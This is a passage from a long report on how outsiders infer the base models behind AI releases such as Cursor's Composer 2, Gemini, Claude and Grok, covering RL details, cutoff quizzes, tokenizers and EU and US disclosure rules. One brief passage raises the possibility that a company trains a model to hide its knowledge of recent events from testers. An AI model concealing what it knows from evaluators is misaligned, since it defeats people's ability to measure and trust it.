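| Model | Questions about programming knowledge (higher is better) | Errors in tracking file changes (lower is better) | Total penalty on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

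DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the code best, with a penalty 15% below Kimi's. The penalty is a sum over the whole codebase, not an average per token, so the models' different tokenizers should matter little. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5, citing its generally strong results and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored scores on agent tasks because RL can change those abilities so much that the base model's scores poorly predict the final model's.

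### What Cursor's reinforcement learning did

The RL used programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with several attempts per task and no task used twice. This avoided one problem of the long ScaleRL runs, where scores on training problems could reflect memorised answers.

Cursor also changed how the algorithm calculates advantages. Cursor subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike DeepSeek, does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are correct, but a small reward for style gives eight of them 1.00 and the other eight 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.01, so dividing by it would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if eight attempts had been right and eight wrong. Without the division, the advantages are only +0.01 and −0.01.

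A penalty for effort discouraged the model from gaining points simply by working longer. It has the form

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. Extra work is therefore expensive on an easy task and relatively cheap on a hard one. Cursor says Composer 2's attempts are about as long as those of other models, so greater length is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though the researchers don't give a token count for Kimi K2.5 in the text.

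The model also learned to summarise its own work when its context window filled up. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so RL reinforced summaries that kept the information the model needed later. Summarising this way could help explain the gain on long tasks, and it depends on both the training and the harness.

Composer 2's average score rose during RL, and so did its best-of-K performance, which counts the best of several attempts. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The result extends the debate about pass@k to a model with about a trillion weights, far larger than the models in the earlier experiments. But Cheng and colleagues proved that coverage can also widen without new strategies, so the result doesn't settle whether the solutions were new.

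### What outsiders can measure

Cursor produced the published comparison between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, apart from the scores it quotes from Moonshot. No independent test of both models in the same harness (the software around the model) seems to have appeared. An outside lab could show how much of the gap comes from the harness by running Kimi K2.5 in several harnesses, including one close to Cursor's, and comparing the results with Composer 2's.

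Separating the effects of continued pretraining and RL is harder. Cursor offers its Composer models only through its own products, so outsiders cannot measure Composer 2's loss or obtain the checkpoint from before RL. DeepSeek, by contrast, published V3.1-Base.

### Reasons for silence and reasons for asking

Cursor hasn't explained in detail why it left out the name. VentureBeat points to the political sensitivity of a Chinese base and to Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion, which rests partly on the idea that it is an AI research company. If Cursor had named the base, customers could also have asked why they should pay for Composer 2 when its starting point is free. Cursor could reasonably answer that it much improved the model's results on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench.

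In an interview published by Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks say that starting from an open model and training it further let Cursor get a useful product to users quickly, before it attempted its own pretraining.

Cursor had not named the base model for Composer 1 either. When someone asked Rush whether it came from an open model, he answered that the team's focus was on RL. Cognition, which makes the rival editor Windsurf, also did not name the base model for its SWE-1.5, saying only that it was "a strong open-source model." Outside observers suspect it was GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

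Business customers may need to know the base model to check licence terms, security and compliance with their supplier rules. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation that covers Composer 2. The chairmen warn of censorship, hidden vulnerabilities and the transfer of customers' data to the Chinese government in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They also say Moonshot has been publicly implicated in distilling American models without permission.

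Some of these concerns are stronger than others. Model weights don't send data to their developer, and Moonshot has stated that Fireworks hosts the model. Biases or vulnerabilities could pass from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 through the weights, but the committees' announcement cites tests of Chinese models in general, not of Composer 2. If the distillation claim is true, some of Composer 2's ability came from American models, which would make it even harder to tell who contributed what.

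Cursor kept its promise to name the base of its next model. Its forum announcement of Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, said that the model "builds on Moonshot’s open-source Kimi K2.5 checkpoint", with Cursor's own continued pretraining. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company credited the improvement to larger-scale training, more advanced RL environments and new learning methods. Both releases start from the same checkpoint, so a new base from Moonshot cannot explain the gain from Composer 2 to 2.5. Cursor may still have changed the continued pretraining as well as the RL, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining data as undisclosed.

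## What Anthropic, Google and xAI say about their base models, and what outsiders infer

Cursor confirmed Composer 2's base model only after a user found its name in network traffic. Google volunteers more, stating under "Model dependencies" in its model cards whether a model derives from an earlier one. Some of the most specific claims about the base of recent Claude models come from an outsider who tested the models' knowledge.

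### Google's dependency line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states, "This model is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model." Taken at face value, this means Google did not start from the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The statement does not rule out training on older models' outputs, and the card lists AI-generated synthetic data among the training material.

Outsiders can infer little about the effect of RL from Gemini 3 Pro, because Google changed the base model and the post-training together and gives no figure for how much either contributed. In the model card, Google attributes part of the improvement over earlier Gemini models to changes in the architecture, and also mentions RL on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

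Three months later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states in its dependency line that "Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro." Google repeats the phrase for the architecture, training dataset, hardware and software, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for each. The new model scores significantly higher on a range of benchmarks, so Google must have added some training, but the card doesn't describe that training.

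The most natural explanation is that Google did more post-training on the same weights. But it could also have given the old base model more mid-training first, or released Gemini 3 Pro from an unfinished pretraining run and built 3.1 Pro on a later checkpoint of that run. Google could fairly describe 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro in all three cases, but the whole gain would come from post-training and longer answers only in the first.

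Some results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card slightly narrow the possible explanations for the model's gains. Google tested its cybersecurity skills with and without Deep Think, an optional mode that spends more computation on each problem. The model did better than Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think, and turning the mode on brought no sign of higher capability, so Deep Think can't explain the gain. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average score relative to human experts rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for 3.1 Pro. Google measured the 3.1 Pro score with Deep Think on, so the mode may account for part of that rise.

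The phrase "based on" also covers models that almost certainly don't have the same weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) uses it for a fast, cheap model designed for high-volume work such as translation. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family applies it to every later member, including image models, a live audio model and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

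Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 uses the same formula: Gemma 4 does not derive from a prior model, and each subsequent model in the family "is based on Gemma 4". The family includes models with 12 billion and 26 billion weights, as their names show. Networks of different sizes can't have identical weights, so "based on" must mean something looser here, such as a shared design, shared data or distillation.

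The phrase is therefore stronger evidence of shared starting weights for some products than for others. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro belong to the same tier and came out three months apart, so they quite likely share starting weights. Flash-Lite is probably a smaller network that learned partly from a larger one. Google says it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how it made Flash-Lite.

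### Two knowledge cutoffs in one model

Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before its release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, from July 2026, lists a cutoff of March 2026. Someone who compared only these two dates might conclude that Google had pretrained a new base model on newer text.

The card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, suggests another explanation, which is that Google took a base model from the Gemini 3 family and trained it further on newer material about selected subjects. The card also gives a cutoff of March 2026, but Google warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, "in line with the Gemini 3 Model Family". The 3.6 card, published only about three weeks earlier, has no such warning beside its date. If 3.6 Flash has the same limitation, readers could not tell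 from the stated cutoff.

Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety report Google published in October 2026, has the same stated cutoff as the two Flash models. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google presents it as a new frontier model trained on the usual kinds of data with typical methods, and warns that its knowledge may be less up to date in some domains. The new version number and the large improvement make a new base likely. But Google gave a similar warning for 3.7 Flash, and calling a model new is a weaker claim than saying it isn't a modification of an earlier one.

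Google published far more about Argon's risks than about how it was made. Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training, in a chapter on safety measures, according to its contents list. Mowshowitz also complains that the report compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, apparently depending on which one Argon beats. This switching also makes it harder to tell what a change in training achieved.

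### When the information comes late

At least one reviewer of Deep Think V2, an upgrade of Google's high-computation mode, learned which model it was based on only after he had tried to make sense of its scores. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* comments that the very large jump on some tests makes more sense in retrospect, because the mode turned out to be based on Gemini 3.1. Before that, the natural comparison was with Gemini 3 Pro, so a reader would have credited longer computation with an improvement that came partly from a better model.

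The mistake also matters for safety. The review quotes an argument that if developers tested their models with large inference budgets, releasing Deep Think would probably add little risk beyond that of Gemini 3 Pro. That argument depends on both products using the same underlying model.

Researchers who use these models in experiments have a similar problem. In *Gemini 3 Pro Preview vs. 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone studying how prompts affect reasoning asks what changed between the two versions. The first half of their results came from Gemini 3, which Google had since deprecated, so the rest had to come from 3.1. If 3.1 does better, either the new prompts or the new model could explain it. Knowing that 3.1 is based on Gemini 3 doesn't solve this, because the added training could have changed the behaviour under study.

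### Grok 4 and its reinforcement learning

xAI drew attention to the amount of RL behind Grok 4, with its July 2025 chart suggesting that RL had taken as much compute as pretraining. A figure often repeated for the same model is that it had about ten times Grok 3's RL compute. If both are right and the two models cost the same to pretrain, Grok 3's RL took a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Total training compute then rose from 1.1 to 2 times the cost of pretraining, or by about 82%.

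Neither ratio shows which base model Grok 4 uses. xAI could have run the longer RL on Grok 3's base, or on a new one that took about as much compute to pretrain. If the base was the same, comparing Grok 3 with Grok 4 would be a large-scale version of comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1. If it was new, Grok 4's lead would reflect both the new base and the longer RL, and the amount of RL would be a poor guide to how much of the lead came from RL.

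xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a cheaper model with reasoning close to Grok 4's. xAI writes that it was "pre-trained on a general purpose data corpus" and then post-trained on various tasks, on tool use and on examples of correct refusals. That description would fit a new, smaller base. It would also fit a model derived from Grok 4, which must itself have gone through pretraining at some point.

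The card emphasizes Grok 4 Fast's much lower latency and cost, which suggests that the model uses fewer weights for each token. However, shorter chains of thought also make a model faster and cheaper, and this one can skip them altogether.

### A quiz on dated events

Anthropic publishes two knowledge cutoffs for its models. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge is fairly complete, and the overall cutoff is the latest date in its training data. Neither date shows which base model a release was built on, so a blogger tried to date the base models behind Claude and GPT models by testing what those models know.

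The 2026 study took events from Wikipedia's lists for particular years, such as "2025 in the United States". Each model had to choose which of eight answers described what had happened on a given day. A model that knows nothing about an event is right 12.5% of the time by guessing, so its error rate should rise towards 87.5% for events after its training data end. The study plotted each model's errors by date to find the point where its knowledge ended.

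That point is hard to locate exactly. With one question a day, for example, a month has about 30 questions, so the monthly score of a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It would sometimes score 20% or more in a month its training data don't cover. Coverage also declines gradually near the end of the data, because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards. Data that stop in March contain much less about events in February than about those of the previous summer.

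Claude Opus 4.7 and the later Claude models in the study had knowledge cutoffs at about the same time, in late December 2025, so the author inferred that they all came from one training run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a cutoff around late February 2026, later than GPT-5.5's, which suggested a separate checkpoint. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to have knowledge of events from after its training. The author attributed this to a high error rate at all dates when the model reasoned only briefly, which also shows how noisy the method can be.

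Anthropic gives May 2026 as both the reliable and the overall knowledge cutoff for Opus 5, but its quiz answers showed no more knowledge than those of earlier models with a published cutoff of January 2026. The same limit appeared with other kinds of question and in a test on software package versions, so an unlucky choice of news events is unlikely to explain the result.

Anthropic may have kept an older base and added newer text in post-training, perhaps on a few subjects that the quiz barely covered. Google's warning about Gemini 3.7 Flash describes this kind of uneven knowledge. Anthropic may also have changed how it assigns published cutoffs. The author noticed that the reliable and overall cutoff dates were identical from Opus 4.7 onwards and wondered whether a new post-training technique explained this.

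A reader of the study asked whether a company might train a model to hide its knowledge of recent events. If so, the quiz would measure only the knowledge the model reveals. The results contain no evidence of this, but they can't rule it out.

The author also asked the models for today's date. Their answers broadly followed the dates from the quiz, except that Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5, and Fable and Opus 5 gave successively later dates despite having almost the same knowledge of events. One interpretation is that Anthropic kept adding recent examples in post-training, which changed the date the models assumed more than their knowledge of past events. If so, a self-reported date reflects post-training more than the base model.

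### Why a matching cutoff is weak evidence

The inference that models with the same cutoff came from the same training run depends on the author's stated assumption that a base model is finished soon after its dataset ends. But preparing a large dataset is expensive, and a company can use the same one for several base models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano are a likely example from the study's own results. They appeared to have the same cutoff, but OpenAI sells them as models of three different sizes, so they can't all have the same weights. They may share data, or the small ones may have learned from the large one.

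Two of Google's models also have matching data cutoffs. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) page gives January 2025 as the cutoff of a Gemma model, the same month as Gemini 3 Pro's. Google presents Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro as separate models, neither of them modified from an earlier one.

A matching cutoff can be weak evidence that two models share a base, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose that two models with the same base have matching cutoffs 90% of the time, and that two models from one company with different bases have them 40% of the time because the company reuses its data. If the probability of a shared base was 50% beforehand, a match raises it to 69% and a mismatch lowers it to 14%.

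Even a mismatch in cutoffs is weaker evidence of separate base models if the company often trains old checkpoints further on newer text. A later cutoff is therefore better evidence that the base weights differ than that the models have no common ancestor.

The quiz still provides fairly good evidence that Opus 5 doesn't use a new base trained on text up to May 2026, whatever the published date. Such a base would normally know something about the spring of that year, and Opus 5 did not. The quiz is much weaker evidence that Opus 5 has the same weights as Opus 4.7, because Anthropic could have trained a new base on the older dataset.

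### Other clues and how they mislead

#### Tokenizers

An outsider can send the same strings to two models and compare how many tokens are billed for each. If the counts differ consistently, the models use different tokenizers. That usually means they have different base models, because a network learns a separate set of numbers for each token. A finished model's tokenizer can be changed, but only with further training.

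Outsiders can also infer something about the data from a tokenizer's vocabulary, when it is known. Common tokenizers are built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so the order of the merges reflects how often each pair appeared. Researchers can use that order to estimate the mix of languages and code in the text used to build the tokenizer, though this mix may differ from that of the model's training data.

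A matching tokenizer also proves little about whether two models share a base model. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, according to Mustafa Suleyman, although it is Microsoft's own base model. And a company can keep one tokenizer through several generations of models.

#### Price and speed

Price can be a very misleading clue to a model's size, as Argon shows. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's $10 and $50. Someone judging by price alone might think Argon is a fifth of Astra's size.

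But the price is temporarily discounted. Engadget also reports that Argon matches Astra's score on an index of several benchmarks at 60% of the cost per task. Since both of Argon's prices are a fifth of Astra's, it must use about three times as many tokens per task, weighted by price. Some of its score may therefore come from longer answers rather than from a cheaper base model of equal quality.

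Speed has similar weaknesses as evidence about a base model, because tokens per second depend on the chips and how many users share them, as well as on the number of weights the model uses for each token.

#### Obscure facts

Researchers can estimate a closed model's size from its score on a quiz of obscure facts. They first give the quiz to open models of known size and fit a curve relating score to size. A model can't work out where a little-known official was born, so it has to have stored the fact, and larger networks can store more facts. RL on reasoning tasks barely improved factual recall in the Olmo and DeepSeek experiments, so the quiz score should depend more on the base model than a mathematics score does.

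Post-training can still distort the size estimate a great deal. DeepSeek trained both Dev1 and R1-Zero from V3-Base, but Dev1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, while R1-Zero scored 30.3%. If, as a made-up example, scores rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, an outsider would conclude that R1-Zero was about 18 times as large as Dev1.

One source of such differences is whether a model guesses or abstains when it is uncertain. Engadget reports hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. A model that abstains more often will get fewer answers right by luck, so an outsider who counts only correct answers may underestimate its size. The amount and quality of the training text also matter, because a small network trained on a lot of text about a subject can outperform a larger one trained on very little.

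#### Names the model gives itself

Models sometimes identify themselves as other models. In the probing study, Sonnet 5 regularly identified itself as GPT-4 when pressed without any other context. The author thought deliberate distillation from GPT-4 very unlikely and suggested that old ChatGPT conversations had ended up in Anthropic's training data, perhaps through an earlier Claude model. DeepSeek found answers by OpenAI models on the web pages it used for V3-Base, so such accidental exposure does happen. When a model gives the wrong name, that is some evidence about its training data but very weak evidence about which weights it started from.

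#### Statistical tests of descent

If two models' weights are public, researchers can compare them directly, as they did for two copies of an OLMo 2 checkpoint. For closed models, researchers have proposed tests that use only the outputs. Researchers give two models the same prompts, count how often the answers agree, and compare that rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated.

Suppose unrelated models choose the same next word on half of 1,000 prompts on average. The number of agreements would have a standard deviation of about 16. If two models agree 620 times, that is more than seven standard deviations above the expected 500, which is very strong evidence of some connection.

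Distillation can produce the same agreement as a shared base, and two separate bases trained on the same data will also agree more often than unrelated ones. The choice of comparison models therefore matters as much as the calculation. To show that Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 share weights, a researcher would ideally compare them with two Claude models that were trained on the same data but have different bases, and outsiders don't know which models those would be.

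Outsiders can also make the opposite error, because heavy post-training can change a model's answers so much that its resemblance to its base becomes hard to detect.

### What is stated and what is inferred

| Lab and model | What the lab states | What outsiders can infer | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model; cutoff January 2025 | New base | Strong, if Google's statement is accurate |
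| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | Same base weights with more training | Moderate; the added training is undisclosed |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | Smaller network, perhaps distilled | Fairly strong on size, weak on method |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cutoff March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | Older base with newer material added | Moderate |
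| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | New frontier model; cutoff March 2026, less current in some domains | New base | Moderate |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and later models in the quiz | Reliable and overall cutoffs | One training run | Moderate for shared data, weak for shared weights |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Both cutoffs May 2026 | No new base trained on general text up to May 2026 | Fairly strong |
| xAI, Grok 4 | RL compute about equal to pretraining compute, by its chart | Much more RL than in Grok 3 | Fairly strong on the amount of RL; no inference about the base |
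| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Pretrained on general data, then post-trained; faster and cheaper than Grok 4 | Fewer weights used per token | Weak to moderate |

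## Rules on documenting a base model

Google's "Model dependencies" line has the same name as a field in two documents that the EU introduced in 2025 for developers of general-purpose AI models such as Gemini, Claude and GPT. One document is for regulators and business customers, and the other is public.

Both implement the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these developers took effect on 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market on that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

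### The EU's two documents

The confidential document is the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025). The form is meant to give companies that sign the code an easy way to compile the information the Act requires. A company gives some of the fields, without waiting for a request, to "downstream" companies, which build products on its model. The EU's AI Office sees a field only if it requests it for a stated purpose, including on behalf of national authorities. Confidentiality rules then protect the answers.

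Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), companies must publish a summary of their training data and must use the Commission's template, even for open models. Companies that fail to comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table combines the two documents:

| Information | AI Office (on request) | National authorities (on request) | Downstream companies | Public |
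|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier marketed models that this one modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main training stages and methods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | Broad range | Broad range | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | One of three broad ranges |
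| Compute for a sample inference task | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The compute field holds a single total, so even the AI Office does not automatically learn how much compute went into RL. The field on training stages, which has a recommended length of 400 words, is more useful. The form's sample answer describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict text and then goes through post-training. A company that answered this way would tell the AI Office whether it had trained a new base model.

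The public summary covers data from every stage from pretraining to post-training, but developers can combine the stages. They report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 would both fall in the top range.

Developers must also publish the latest month in which they collected training data. That date, like a knowledge cutoff, is weak evidence about the base model.

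The summary is more informative about distillation. A developer that trains on another model's outputs must name that model if it is on the market. The developer must also give some information about any unreleased model of its own whose outputs it used, but the template does not explicitly require a name. A lab that distils a large internal model into a product can therefore leave outsiders unsure where the product's abilities came from.

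### When two releases count as one model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model by its large pretraining run and treat anything the same company later does to it as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, if Gemini 3.1 Pro started from Gemini 3 Pro's weights, the two are legally one model, however much the scores improved. The law firm Orrick interprets the text the same way in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) and concludes that a company never creates a new model by fine-tuning its own.

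The definition is close to what outsiders want to know about two releases, but the public doesn't necessarily see how a company applies it. The form's model-name field lists the public versions that the documentation covers, so two releases from one pretraining run could appear there together. Regulators and downstream companies can see that list. A shared entry in the public summary is weaker evidence that two releases came from one run, because a developer may use one summary for several different models if its contents would be identical for each.

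The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### One third of the original compute

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

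Suppose a base model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which puts the threshold at 1 × 10²⁴. The table shows what happens if RL adds 20%, 40% or 300% of the base's compute:

| RL compute | Total compute | If another company runs the RL | If the base's developer runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (0.6 × 10²⁴) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Does not become a provider | Same model |
| 40% (1.2 × 10²⁴) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Becomes a provider | Same model |
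| 300% (9 × 10²⁴) | 12 × 10²⁴ | Becomes a provider, with extra duties | Same model, with extra duties |

The extra duties in the last row depend on a separate threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. RL can push a model over the threshold no matter which company does the RL, because the total includes the compute used to train the starting weights.

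In the 40% case, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document its own training and data, and name the model it modified in its public summary. If the original model already counted as a systemic-risk model, the new provider would also take on all the systemic-risk duties.

Composer 2 corresponds to the 300% case, according to Cursor's own rough figure. The EU template would then require Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 publicly if it offers Composer 2 in the EU and Kimi K2.5 was already on the market there.

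In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the one-third threshold, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently exceed it.

#### If the original compute is secret

A modifier often can't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and the Model Documentation Form doesn't give downstream companies that figure. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

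The base model in the example is below the systemic-risk line, so the lower threshold would apply. That threshold is only about 1% of the base's actual training compute, so even the company that added 20% would become a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create legal duties for another developer that modifies its model. This is less of a problem with an open model if the modifier can estimate the compute from the number of weights and training tokens.

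The estimates are also open to dispute, because the Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30%. If the base and RL estimates are each off by 30% in opposite directions, a reported 40% could be anywhere from 22% to 74%, and a reported 20% could be as high as 37%. Only the 300% case is clearly on one side of the threshold.

#### Which parts of RL count

Much of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts, and the guidelines are unclear about whether that compute counts for every model. For a model below the systemic-risk line, they define training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A company could argue that this covers only the updates themselves. If generation took three quarters of the RL compute, the 40% case would count as 10% on that reading, which is under the threshold.

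For systemic-risk models, the Commission says providers must also count the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute for any RL attempts that the algorithm discards would also count.

The guidelines let providers leave out the training of reward models and of any "parent" model used for distillation. The second exclusion could hide a lot of RL. When a developer distils RL-trained specialists into one model, the compute used to generate the specialists' answers may count towards the final model, but the developer can leave out the compute used for the specialists' RL training.

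### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) counts RL compute more explicitly. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or RL. If a lab's base model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, adding 20% through RL would bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold, while adding 40% would bring it over, to 1.12 × 10²⁶.

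The result may differ if another company runs the RL. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. A company that added 40% to this base model's compute would itself have used only 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it probably wouldn't qualify. One that added 300% would have used 2.4 × 10²⁶ and would qualify.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and any involvement of outside evaluators. An ordinary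 model card is enough if it contains all this.

The report doesn't have to cover the base model, the training stages or the amount of compute. The developer doesn't have to state whether the release is a new model or a modified one, since both require the same report. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A lab could judge this by changes in capability or risk, in which case a report after a long RL run would not be evidence of a new base model.

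SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A misleading claim about a base model would break this rule only if it related to one of those subjects. For example, a lab might justify a lighter risk assessment by falsely claiming that a release has the same base as a model it has already tested.

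New York's RAISE Act is now very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and says that companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers.

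MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act follows California's definition of covered models. If that extends to how developers count compute, they must include later RL in New York too. The act also requires a transparency report for a substantially modified model, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as mirroring California's requirement.

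Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. The office could perhaps define a substantial modification more precisely than California does. It is less certain that it could require developers to name a base model, since its rules have to implement what is already in the Act.

### What a lab can still leave unsaid

None of these rules requires a lab to state publicly that two successive releases share a base. The EU template comes closest, because it requires developers to name any model on the EU market that their new release modifies. But labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release their base models.

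If a lab releases model A and then trains it further to make model B, B is a modification of a marketed model, and B's public summary should name A. If the lab instead makes B by running new RL on the unreleased base it used for A, B is not a modification of A in the ordinary sense, and the lab could reasonably leave the field for the earlier model's name empty. It could also follow the Commission's broader definition, treat B as a further version of the same model, and update A's summary, which it must do every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary materially.

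If V3-Base, the downloadable base of DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, counts as being on the EU market, DeepSeek would have to name it in the summaries for both models. A closed lab with the same training history might not have to name its base, because it never released it.

Even a completed field may not prove that the models share weights, because Google uses the phrase "based on" loosely. The laws also don't require a public score for the base model, such as the log-perplexity figures that Pachocki wants companies to use when setting limits.

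### Disclosure in practice

Since 2023, researchers have published a yearly index of how much companies disclose. For the latest edition, from December 2025, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

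Training compute and training data were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls this an industry-wide problem. It also notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

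The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, whose low scores pulled the average down. The total score is also a poor guide to whether a company identifies its base models, because it covers many unrelated subjects, such as how people use a model after release. The index came out eight months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it can't show whether enforcement has made companies more open.

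## Comparing model generations when the base model is unknown

When labs don't have to disclose the base model, people comparing two releases usually have only names, scores and prices to go on, and can easily credit a gain to the wrong cause.

### Version numbers

OpenAI's version numbers used to mark large increases in pretraining compute. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5. This couldn't be inferred from benchmark results, because Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A reader who assumed from the name that GPT-5 had a far larger base model would have credited pretraining with gains that OpenAI probably got mainly from post-training.

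The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* explains that the number in OpenAI's model names now marks the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are performance tiers that OpenAI can update separately. Neither part of the name identifies a base model.

Models with the same version number can also differ widely in capability. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so that gap is more than a year of progress.

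Even readers who correctly guess that a model has a new base can't tell from that how much the base helped. DeepSeek's V4 has a new base, but V4-Pro scores only 2.8 points above V3.2 on the index. R1 scored 6.6 points above V3, even though they share a base.

### Gains that come with more tokens

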